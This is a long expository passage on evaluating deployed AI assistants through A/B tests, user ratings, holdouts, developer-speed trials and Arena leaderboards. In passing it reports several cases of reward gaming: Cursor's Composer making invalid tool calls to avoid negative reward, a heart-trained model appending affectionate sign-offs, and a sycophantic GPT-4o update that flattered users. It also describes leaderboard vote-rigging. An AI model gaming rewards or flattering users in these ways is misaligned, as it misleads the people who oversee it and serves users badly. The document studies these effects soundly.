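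People don't tire of every pleasing quality. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed users' views, with neutral and challenging ones. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and the gap with the neutral group widened. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. People might still have tired of the assistant in a longer trial, but ratings of its answers would not have measured its effect on their social lives.

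A hypothetical company that tests two new models for a week could choose the wrong one because of these effects:

| Model | Users satisfied in week 1 | Users satisfied in week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 74% | 74% |
| More capable model | 70% | 80% |
| More flattering model | 80% | 70% |

After one week, the company would release the flattering model and drop the capable one, although ten weeks would have reversed both decisions.

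Plotting the difference between the versions by week shows whether it is still changing, but the company must keep track of the people who leave. The company can also follow the design of the image experiment by collecting opening prompts from both groups in weeks 1 and 10, running all of them on both models and having reviewers judge the answers. If the new model's advantage is larger on its users' week 10 prompts than on their week 1 prompts, and the current model's users' prompts show no similar change, the new model's users have probably learned to ask for more.

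Comparing two versions of an assistant requires a separate group of users for each, because someone who has spent a month with one version may no longer judge the other as a new user would. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

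## Randomized comparisons inside a deployed product

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by randomly assigning models or answers to users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) looks for measurements that predict the results of such experiments before launch, but still treats the experiments as the standard for decisions. Randomization makes the groups alike at assignment, but users then choose whether to rate, reply or leave, and these choices can bias the comparison again.

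### Assigning each user to a model

In an A/B test randomized by user, each person gets one of two models for the whole test. The two groups differ only by chance in their tasks, patience and habits, so a clear difference in what they do afterwards comes from the models. If the company assigned models by message instead, a conversation would mix both models' answers, and nobody could tell which model's answers led the user to return.

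*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on Meta's AI characters, which people chat with in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and compared it for seven days with another 10% on the current model. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch raised engagement. The other, V12, barely changed how many people engaged but reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. Meta's reward model had not predicted this drop. It had scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, a larger share than for the successful versions.

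An A/B test requires no effort from users, but some of them get the worse model. It also measures the combined effect of everything that changed in the new version. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a test of a coding model at Cursor, which makes a code editor. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, so some users may have been happier just because they waited less. Cursor could separate the effects of quality and speed by giving a third group the new model at the old speed.

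### Ratings that come after assignment

Suppose two models each satisfy 80% of users, and the company randomly assigns 100,000 conversations to each model, with one answer per conversation. Under model A, satisfied and dissatisfied users both rate 2% of answers. Under model B, satisfied users rate 4%, perhaps because B ends its answers with a cheerful invitation to react.

| | Model A | Model B |
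|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 400 |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | 80% | 89% |

Model B appears to win by nine points, although users like both models equally. Random assignment made the two groups of users alike, but the company is comparing only the users who left ratings, and the model they used affected whether they did. Counting thumbs-up per answer is also misleading, because B gets twice as many.

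Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn social scientists against the general mistake of dropping, subsetting or adjusting cases using anything the experiment could have affected. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emails asking how to vote. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails signed with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those signed with Latino names. The original researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. But some officials may have answered only the white names, so the two sets of replies may come from different kinds of officials.

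Researchers can limit a randomized comparison to a subset of users without biasing it if the assigned version couldn't have affected who is in the subset. *E-TRIALS* (2025) describes two experiments on homework help in which students saw their assigned kind of help only after pressing a "Get Help" button. The button looked the same in both groups, so the researchers could safely drop students who never pressed it. Likewise, an assistant company can drop users who never opened the product during the test, or compare only users whose first prompt was about code, because they wrote it before seeing either model's answer. It can't safely compare only users who sent at least five messages, because the quality of the first answer affects who sends that many.

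The same problem can affect ordinary product metrics. Meta's measure of engagement depth is the average activity of users who engaged at all during the week. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users engage with the old model and send 20 messages each. With the new model, the same 500 still send 20 messages each, and 50 more users send two each. Depth falls from 20 to 18.4, although nobody sends fewer messages. The average over all 1,000 assigned users rises from 10 to 10.1. Meta's other measure, engagement breadth, avoids the problem because it averages over everyone in the group.

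A model can also change its accept rate by making fewer suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that a new version of Cursor's code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. Together, these changes imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions. If users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 253 of 790. That may still be a real improvement, because they would dismiss 537 suggestions instead of 750, but the accept rate alone doesn't show whether the improvement came from more accepted suggestions or fewer dismissed ones.

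Training makes this worse because the model can learn to exploit the gap. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

### Outcomes for everyone assigned

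The company can fix this by comparing an outcome it can observe for every assigned user, whether or not they rate. For example, it can compare the share of all assigned users in each group who came back within two weeks. It can also have reviewers judge a random sample of answers from each group. In the example above, reviewers would find that both models satisfy about 80% of users.

Both repairs have limits. Reviewers are expensive and may disagree with users, as the BlenderBot 3 study showed. Whether people return depends on much besides the answers, so better answers change the return rate very little. *SERM* (2026) reports an A/B test of a new model in a search product. Negative feedback fell by 1.2%, but 14-day retention rose by 0.036%. If half of all users normally return, a company would need about 30 million users in each group to reliably detect a gain of 0.036 percentage points.

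Randomly inviting users to give ratings doesn't remove the bias, because users can still choose not to reply. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* proposes estimators that correct for this bias, and distinguishes the effect on everyone from the effect on those who were treated and responded. Like weighting by topic, these estimators rely on recorded features to explain who replies.

Even a fair comparison measures only the outcomes the company chose to record. OpenAI runs A/B tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025, the tests of a GPT-4o update looked favourable, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update but began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The users in the test may well have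 liked it, so a larger test of the same outcomes would probably have given the same result.

### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose one model really gets 86% thumbs-up and another 87%, and nothing biases the ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the company needs the following number of ratings for each model:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.86 \times 0.14 + 0.87 \times 0.13)}{0.01^2} \approx 18{,}300$$

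The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If users rate 2% of answers, collecting 18,300 ratings takes about 915,000 answers per model. Detecting a difference of half a point instead of one point takes roughly four times as many ratings and answers.

The formula treats ratings as independent, but ratings from the same user tend to be similar. If each rater gives $m$ ratings with correlation $\rho$, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the company needs about 40,000 ratings per model, which takes about two million answers.

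In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of three models. Two of the models had extra training to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of answers get one. Each model received at least a million prompts, so the baseline model would have collected roughly 1,000 hearts. The mildly trained model received 9.7% more, or about 100 extra. Chance typically produces a difference of about 45, so this result is only just distinguishable from luck, and less so if some users gave many hearts. The strongly trained model received 28% more than the baseline, which is very unlikely to be luck.

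Hearts are a kind of rating, so the test can't show that more users were satisfied. When hearts were given too much weight in training, the model began to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

A large sample doesn't protect against bias. If satisfied users of the new model become 9% more likely to leave a rating, relative to dissatisfied ones, an unchanged satisfaction rate of 86% will be measured as 87%. So even a company with two million answers per model needs the reviewed samples described above.

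### Two answers side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, both models answer the same prompt and the user picks one. Google occasionally shows such pairs in AI Studio. As with regenerated pairs, differences between users and topics cancel out. The company learns which answer users prefer at that moment, but not whether either was good or how the rest of the conversation would have gone with each model.

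This design asks more of users than an A/B test. They have to read two answers, and posts on OpenAI's forum describe how annoying that can be:

- *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* comes from someone who objects to testing ChatGPT for free and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears.
- In *Stupid Feature*, a user complains of having to choose between two practically identical answers, or two wrong ones.
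- The user who wrote *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* wants to help but finds long answers cramped into narrow boxes.

A few complaints don't show how common these reactions are, but they suggest which comparisons go missing. Suppose 60% of comparisons involve short answers, where the new model wins 55% of the time, and 40% involve long ones, where it wins 35%. It would win 47% of all comparisons. If three quarters of the users with long answers abandon the comparison, the new model wins 52% of the rest, and the company picks the wrong model. The company knows which prompts triggered a comparison, so it can weight short and long answers by their true shares. It should also record abandoned comparisons instead of deleting them.

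In a longer conversation, the answer a user picks becomes part of the history, which may then suit one model better than the other. When Meta's paid annotators compared two models over several turns, the conversation continued with one of the two answers chosen at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. Doing this with real users would make half of those with a preference continue from an answer they had just rejected.

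### Random answers with recorded probabilities

An A/B test compares two complete models, but the company doesn't learn much from it about answers that neither model gives. In the earlier weekend-trip example, the old model almost never recommended Nantes, so the company couldn't learn from its log whether users would like that advice. For 5% of trip requests, the company could pick Lyon, Lille or Nantes with equal probability, instruct the model to recommend that town, and record the probability of one third. These ratings can then help evaluate any model that recommends one of these towns, and no rating needs a weight above 3. Raising the temperature would be a worse way to get variety, because it also changes the wording, and the probability of each exact text would again be tiny.

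Randomized comparisons give some users worse advice. Suppose Lyon satisfies 80% of users and Nantes 60%. Estimating approval of Nantes to within five points takes about 370 ratings. If 2% of users leave a rating, the product must recommend Nantes to 18,500 users, and about 3,700 of them will be disappointed who would have been happy with Lyon. If the product asks these users for a rating and 30% reply, about 1,230 users are enough, and about 250 are disappointed. But the company then has to consider whether the users who reply differ from those who don't.

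Recording the probability of each choice when the assistant makes it is much easier than reconstructing it later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* reports that, in a pilot of 23 sessions, its reconstructed probabilities for the assistant's choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the assistant chose a tool 20% of the time but the reconstructed probability is 36%, each of those records gets a little over half its proper weight.

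*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) compares experimenting with a chatbot's answers to randomization in medicine, and argues that chatbot engineers have more freedom to experiment because the stakes are often lower. *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (2025) proposes a system that chooses among several models at each step of a conversation. The system predicts how well each model would do, adds a bonus where the prediction is uncertain to encourage exploration, and uses the model with the highest total.

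The bonus makes the system try neglected models, but it doesn't create a randomized log. The system always picks the model with the highest total, so apart from ties each choice has a probability of either 1 or 0 given the earlier data. A company that wants to reuse the log for off-policy evaluation would have to add random selection. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that researchers have tested many exploration schemes only in simplified settings.

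Cursor's code completion model learns from random variation in its own suggestions. The model samples its suggestions, training reinforces those that users accept, and Cursor then deploys the updated model to collect new data. Jain explains that the training method is valid only for samples from the current model. Cursor therefore gathers fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round, and doesn't need to reweight old data. Code completion suits this approach because users accept or ignore every suggestion they see, whereas most answers from a chat assistant get no comparable signal.

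### Keeping some users on an old model

A long-running holdout is a small random group of users who keep the old model for months while everyone else gets each update. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the updates, including what users gradually learn to do with better models and which pleasing model behaviors they tire of.

Nie and colleagues report that engagement grew substantially over their eight releases, but say that the model updates don't explain all of the growth. A holdout could have separated the effect of the models from the effect of other changes. Adding up the gains from the eight weekly tests would not have been enough, because a gain measured in the first week may later fade or grow.

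Adding up the gains from successful tests also overstates the total when a company releases only the winning versions. Suppose a new model truly improves a measure by 1%, and chance typically moves a test's result by two percentage points either way. The statistically significant gains will average about 4.8%, because a result needs luck to reach significance. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) examines this effect in one product team's 1,026 experiments, 168 of which passed a significance threshold, and finds a larger bias in smaller tests. Rerunning a winning test without selecting on the new result gives an unbiased estimate, and a holdout does something similar for a whole year of releases.

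Users in the holdout miss months of improvements, and the company has to keep an old model running for them. If the company finds a safety problem, it has to fix the old model too, which makes the comparison less clean. Users may also switch models in a menu or leave. The company should still count them in the group it assigned them to, since those who switch probably cared most about the difference.

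### When people avoid the condition they dislike

Random assignment also leaves out people who refuse to take part. METR, the organisation behind the software benchmark mentioned earlier, ran into this problem with experienced open-source developers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took longer when AI was allowed than when it was forbidden. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers described tasks they planned to do in their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

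| Experiment and developers | Change in time when METR allowed AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second experiment points to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speedup is larger, since more developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

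Suppose AI shortens six of a developer's ten equally long tasks by 5% and the other four by 60%, an average saving of 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will estimate a saving of 5%. This estimate is correct for the submitted tasks, because AI use was randomly assigned among them, but not for all of the developer's work.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks for which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. Comparing only finished tasks creates the same kind of bias as comparing only users who gave ratings. If developers abandoned the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look too fast and the benefit of AI too small.

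METR calls its new data an "unreliable signal" of the current effect of AI. It believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much faster. It also thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds.

An independent reanalysis of METR's published data estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%. This fits METR's account, since people would withhold the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. But the reanalysis gives no confidence intervals, and its author chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. A rough adjustment gives a speedup of 20%, assuming that half the data is missing and resembles the most favourable cases. Analysing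 the submitted tasks cannot show whether that assumption is right.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Allowing or forbidding AI for each developer's entire workload would reduce selection among tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. An assistant company would face the same tradeoff if users could leave its holdout group.

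### Objections to experimenting on users

One objection to randomized tests is that some users get worse answers. The usual reply is that an untested release exposes everyone to the new model, while a test exposes a few people for a short time. Companies can also screen out weak models before testing them on users. Han and colleagues had their reward model score ten earlier models on 10,000 fixed prompts, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. Such screening predicts Love reactions, not accuracy or safety, so it can't replace other checks.

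Jin and Syrgkanis argue that experiments that randomize the choice of model stay small because they disrupt people's work. They tried six ways of estimating a model's value, most of which combined a small experiment with a large log of use in which people chose their own models. No method was best in every case. Methods that used the log could reintroduce its bias, and those that used only the experiment were imprecise when the experiment was small.

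The argument from low stakes also has limits, because people ask assistants medical, legal and personal questions. A company can exclude these questions from its randomized comparisons, which seems right, but it then has less evidence about the answers that matter most.

Another objection concerns consent, since people in an ordinary A/B test may not know about it, unlike the forum user who deletes chats. If a company lets users opt out before it assigns them to groups, the comparison is still fair for those who remain, but it may not apply to those who opted out. OpenAI has said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch for users interested in giving feedback. These volunteers have agreed to the experiment, but they probably like new models more than most users do.

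Experiments can also lose a company money and trust. In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, a ChatGPT user blames a side-by-side choice for losing about two weeks of consulting work and threatens to move to Claude. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its public pricing pages so that Claude Code no longer appeared in the $20-a-month plan. Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*, reports that an Anthropic executive described this as a test on 2% of new sign-ups. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, recounts that the company then restored the pages, and calls the episode a "trust bonfire".

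That test varied prices rather than answers, and Anthropic's mistake was to show the change to people outside the experiment. A company can avoid this by keeping the test invisible to everyone else, but that makes consent a harder problem, because outsiders can't object to an experiment they never hear about.

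## Public platforms where volunteers vote on randomly paired models

The experiments in the previous section run inside one company's product, and outsiders rarely see the results. Arena is a public website where anyone can compare models from many companies, and it ranks the models by visitors' votes. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes to date.

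### From votes to scores

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two other buttons, "tie" and "both are bad". Visitors can also chat with models they pick by name, but LMArena doesn't count votes from those chats in the ranking.

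The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number $\xi$. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

The site finds the scores that best fit the recorded votes and shows them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, and B wins 75% of its battles with model C. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, a lead of 70 points, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, a lead of 191 points. The scoring method multiplies the odds, so it predicts that A beats C at 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if the two have never been paired.

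Leading models on Arena have similar scores. In mid-October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points and the tenth-placed model had 1,494, according to ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). With a 31-point lead, Argon would win about 54% of its battles with the tenth-placed model.

### What the random pairing secures

Because the site picks both models and hides their names, neither model has an advantage for a given prompt and voter. For example, a voter who likes concise prose can't choose a concise model and then rate it highly.

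According to its policy, Arena (2026) typically samples public models with equal probability but shows new and leading ones more often. It corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which is possible because it sets the sampling probabilities itself. The weights can't correct for who visits, who asks about code or who votes, because those probabilities are unknown.

### A ranking that turns on the mix of prompts

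If model A wins 60% of its battles with model B on coding prompts and 40% on everyday ones, the overall winner depends on how many votes come from each kind of prompt.

| Share of votes on coding prompts | A's share of all votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | +35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 45% | −35 |
| 5% | 41% | −63 |

The pairing is random in every row, and more votes would only make each figure more precise. The mix of topics can also differ between votes and prompts. If half the prompts are about code, but programmers vote after 60% of their battles and everyone else after 20%, then 75% of the votes are about code and model A wins.

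A company can work out A's win rate for its own mix of prompts if it knows A's win rate for each kind. A law firm whose staff rarely write code would look at the bottom row. The calculation assumes that the site's everyday prompts resemble the firm's, which is doubtful for legal work.

Win rates differ a lot by topic. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 29 of 30 on programming games in Python but only 16 of 30 on film recommendations. A language model judged these answers, so visitors might have voted differently.

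### Who visits and what they ask

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their visitors to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each.

Coding is common on Arena. In the October 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 in its high setting had 79,415 votes, of which 20,617 (26%) counted toward its coding score. The share was similar for other leading models. Technical help made up around 5% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025. The categories don't match exactly, and many programmers have moved to separate coding tools, so Arena may be closer to the use of AI overall than to the use of a chat assistant. But the difference could change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. A model that won 70% of coding votes and 45% of the others would get 51% of all votes if a quarter were about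 code, and 46% if a twentieth were.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model has votes only from the older mix. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task and gradually shifted the battles from one kind to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

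Some kinds of work are missing from the votes altogether. At the time of the study, prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, roughly 2,000 words, so nobody could paste in a long contract.

### Missing votes and stricter voters

Arena has 82 million votes and more than 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Many of those conversations are ordinary chats that don't call for a vote, so this ratio doesn't show how often people abandon battles. Researchers can't calculate that rate from the log the platform released in August 2024 either, because every record in it includes a vote. If visitors tend to give up on long answers, as in the side-by-side example in the previous section, the ranking will favour models that do well on short ones. The site could help by publishing how many battles between each pair of models ended without a vote.

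The people who do vote have become harder to please. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

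Even if new voters are stricter than old ones, that doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. They identified voters by internet address, which several people can use. The log contains no prompt text, so they could adjust only for labels such as language and difficulty. People may have asked harder questions in ways the labels don't capture.

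If a product's users also become stricter, the thumbs-up share of an unchanged model will fall, and the company may look for a fault that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues used the other unchanged models to correct for rising strictness. For each model, they estimated the general rise each month from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company with a long-running holdout could do the same.

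### Length, style and missed errors

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Arena therefore adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model. If $z$ is one such measure, for example length, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta (z_A - z_B)\right]}}$$

where $\beta$ is the advantage that voters give to a longer answer, whichever model wrote it. Suppose two models are equally good, the longer answer always has a 60% chance of winning, and A writes the longer one in 80% of battles. A then wins 56% of the votes, a lead of 42 points. In the 20% of battles where B writes more, B wins 60%, so the regression attributes A's whole lead to length and gives the two models equal scores. If A always wrote the longer answer, their battles alone couldn't separate length from quality, and the estimate of $\beta$ would have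 to come from battles between other models.

The adjusted score estimates how A would do if its answers were as long as B's and nothing else about them changed. This is a strong assumption, since a longer travel plan may cover more days. Length also depends on which model wrote the answer, and Montgomery and colleagues warn that adjusting for anything an experiment can affect may bias the results. A company choosing a model should look at both the adjusted and unadjusted scores, since its users will get A's answers at their usual length.

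Voters also miss errors. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students check a random sample of battles against outside sources, which took three to five minutes per battle. GPT-4-Turbo beat the weaker Llama-2-13b 81% of the time according to voters, and 87% and 89% of the time according to the two students. Its lead on the points scale was about 250 points based on the votes and 330 to 370 based on the students' judgements. In 2026, Arena added a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026).

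Developers can exploit voters' preferences. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that ranked well. The platform said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* reports that the ordinary version performed significantly worse.

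### Private tests and unequal sampling

Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, so the company can pick the variant with the highest score.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality even if all the variants are identical. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, chance typically moves its score by about 6 points either way, judging by the margins in the October 2026 ranking. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would then score about 12 points too high on average, enough to have lifted the tenth-placed model in that ranking to third.

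Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points would indeed require variants of one model to typically differ by about 65 points, twice the gap between first and tenth place. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the calculation above.

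The two sides also disagree about a real test in which the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena attributes the difference to chance because the margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from chance by keeping only the higher score.

The platform says new votes soon remove this advantage. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the score and 2,000 new ones arrive, the 12 points shrink to about 7. LMArena promised that if more than ten variants were tested, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score. Calculating the released model's score from new votes alone would also remove the bias, but a precise score would take longer. If the variants really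 differ, the company also gains by choosing the one Arena's voters prefer, and new votes won't remove that gain.

Singh and colleagues also criticize LMArena for sampling models unequally. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and fully open-source models received a further 8.9%. LMArena answers that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models make up 40.9% of the total, which is close to the study's combined 38.6%. Weighting stops unequal sampling from directly biasing the scores, but some companies still collect far more prompts that they can learn from.

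Both sides have a stake. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the platform, and the platform sells evaluations to AI companies, according to LMArena (2026).

### Rigged votes

Small leads also make the ranking easier to manipulate. In the October 2026 ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 had 6,272 votes and ranked second, 18 points behind Argon. If it otherwise won half its battles, about 340 extra votes in its favour would close the gap. A 2025 Fast Company headline cited in *Arena (AI platform)* also gives the number of rigged votes needed to skew the ranking as "hundreds".

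Someone rigging the votes on a model would have to wait for the site to show it and then recognise it from its anonymous answers. If it appeared in 5% of battles, casting 340 votes on it would take about 6,800 battles. The site removes conversations that mention a model's name, which makes models harder to recognise.

Chiang and colleagues also tried to detect unusual users by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tested this on 25 ordinary users and 25 unusual ones, some of whom had typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of the unusual users and one ordinary user. It would probably catch fewer deliberate cheats, who could vote honestly except in the battles they wanted to influence.

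### Voting while working

Some researchers have moved the vote to places where people already use AI. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a free extension for a popular code editor that shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other, in random order. Programmers press one key to accept the upper suggestion or another to accept the lower, and the extension counts this as a vote. They can also ignore both and keep typing.

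The study's setting removes prompts that people invent to test a model. Most requests were to fill a gap in existing code, a task that makes up only 2.6% of Arena's coding prompts. The study's ranking of ten models correlated at 0.62 with Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with Arena's general ranking. With so few models, the true correlation with the coding ranking could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, so the study can't show how much the setting affects the ranking.

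The extension introduces new kinds of selection. Its users are programmers who heard about it in open-source communities and were willing to install it, which probably excludes many people with confidential code. In three months, 1,642 users received 4.5 million suggestions and cast 11,604 votes. If a pair counts as two suggestions, users voted on about one pair in 200, although they may never have looked at many of the pairs.

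Users were also less likely to vote when they had to wait longer. The extension shows both suggestions only when the slower one is ready, so a slow model reduces votes for its opponent as well as itself, and the delay doesn't favour either. But if long files cause long waits, the ranking will underrepresent work on long files. The ranking also doesn't measure speed, which matters to anyone choosing a model for this job. Chi and colleagues reduced the typical wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by showing faster pairs more often.

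Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs comparisons in its chat product, ChatLab. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Showdown*, describe a version for spoken prompts, which shows two answers to fewer than 5% of them. People use ChatLab for their own purposes, so fewer prompts should be written just to test the models. Scale leaves out greetings and recordings under five seconds to spare users pointless comparisons. But short prompts tend to reveal which models mishear people, so a model that struggles with them may rank too high. In early turns, models mostly lost because they misunderstood the audio, while from the eleventh turn onwards they more often lost because of the quality of the content.

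### Votes as training data

Developers also train on data from these platforms. Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, let a company testing an unreleased model receive up to 20% of its votes.

A blind vote is better evidence for a reward model than a pair from the regenerate button. Both answers are generated at the same time, whereas the regenerate button produces a second answer only because the first disappointed someone. But a reward model trained on these votes will also learn the voters' preference for longer answers and their tolerance of factual errors, and its training data will contain few prompts of the kinds that Arena's visitors rarely type.

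Singh and colleagues tested how much a model can gain from the platform's data by training three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

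| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The extra data more than doubled the win rate without improving the exam score. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the gain might not appear in the live ranking. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation is for models in general and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The experiment also used the battles as examples to imitate, so it is better evidence of the value of the prompts and answers than of the votes.

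A company that trains on Arena votes can't treat its Arena rank as an independent check. Testing on later votes helps only partly, because 7.3% of the prompts in a December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January. The company should remove these repeats from its test set and give more weight to training pairs whose prompts resemble those its own users send. It can use old preferences between two answers, since these stayed stable, but a "both are bad" vote from 2023 reflects a lower standard than one from 2024.

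## Training on deployment feedback and deciding on a release

When a company trains its assistant on votes from a public platform or reactions from its own users, the ratings can be misleading for two reasons. They may come from unusual users or conversations, which is a selection effect, or users may approve of answers that serve them badly, such as praise for a weak plan. Either fault can raise the thumbs-up share above what the answers deserve, but the two need different remedies.

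### Unrepresentative ratings and a taste for flattery

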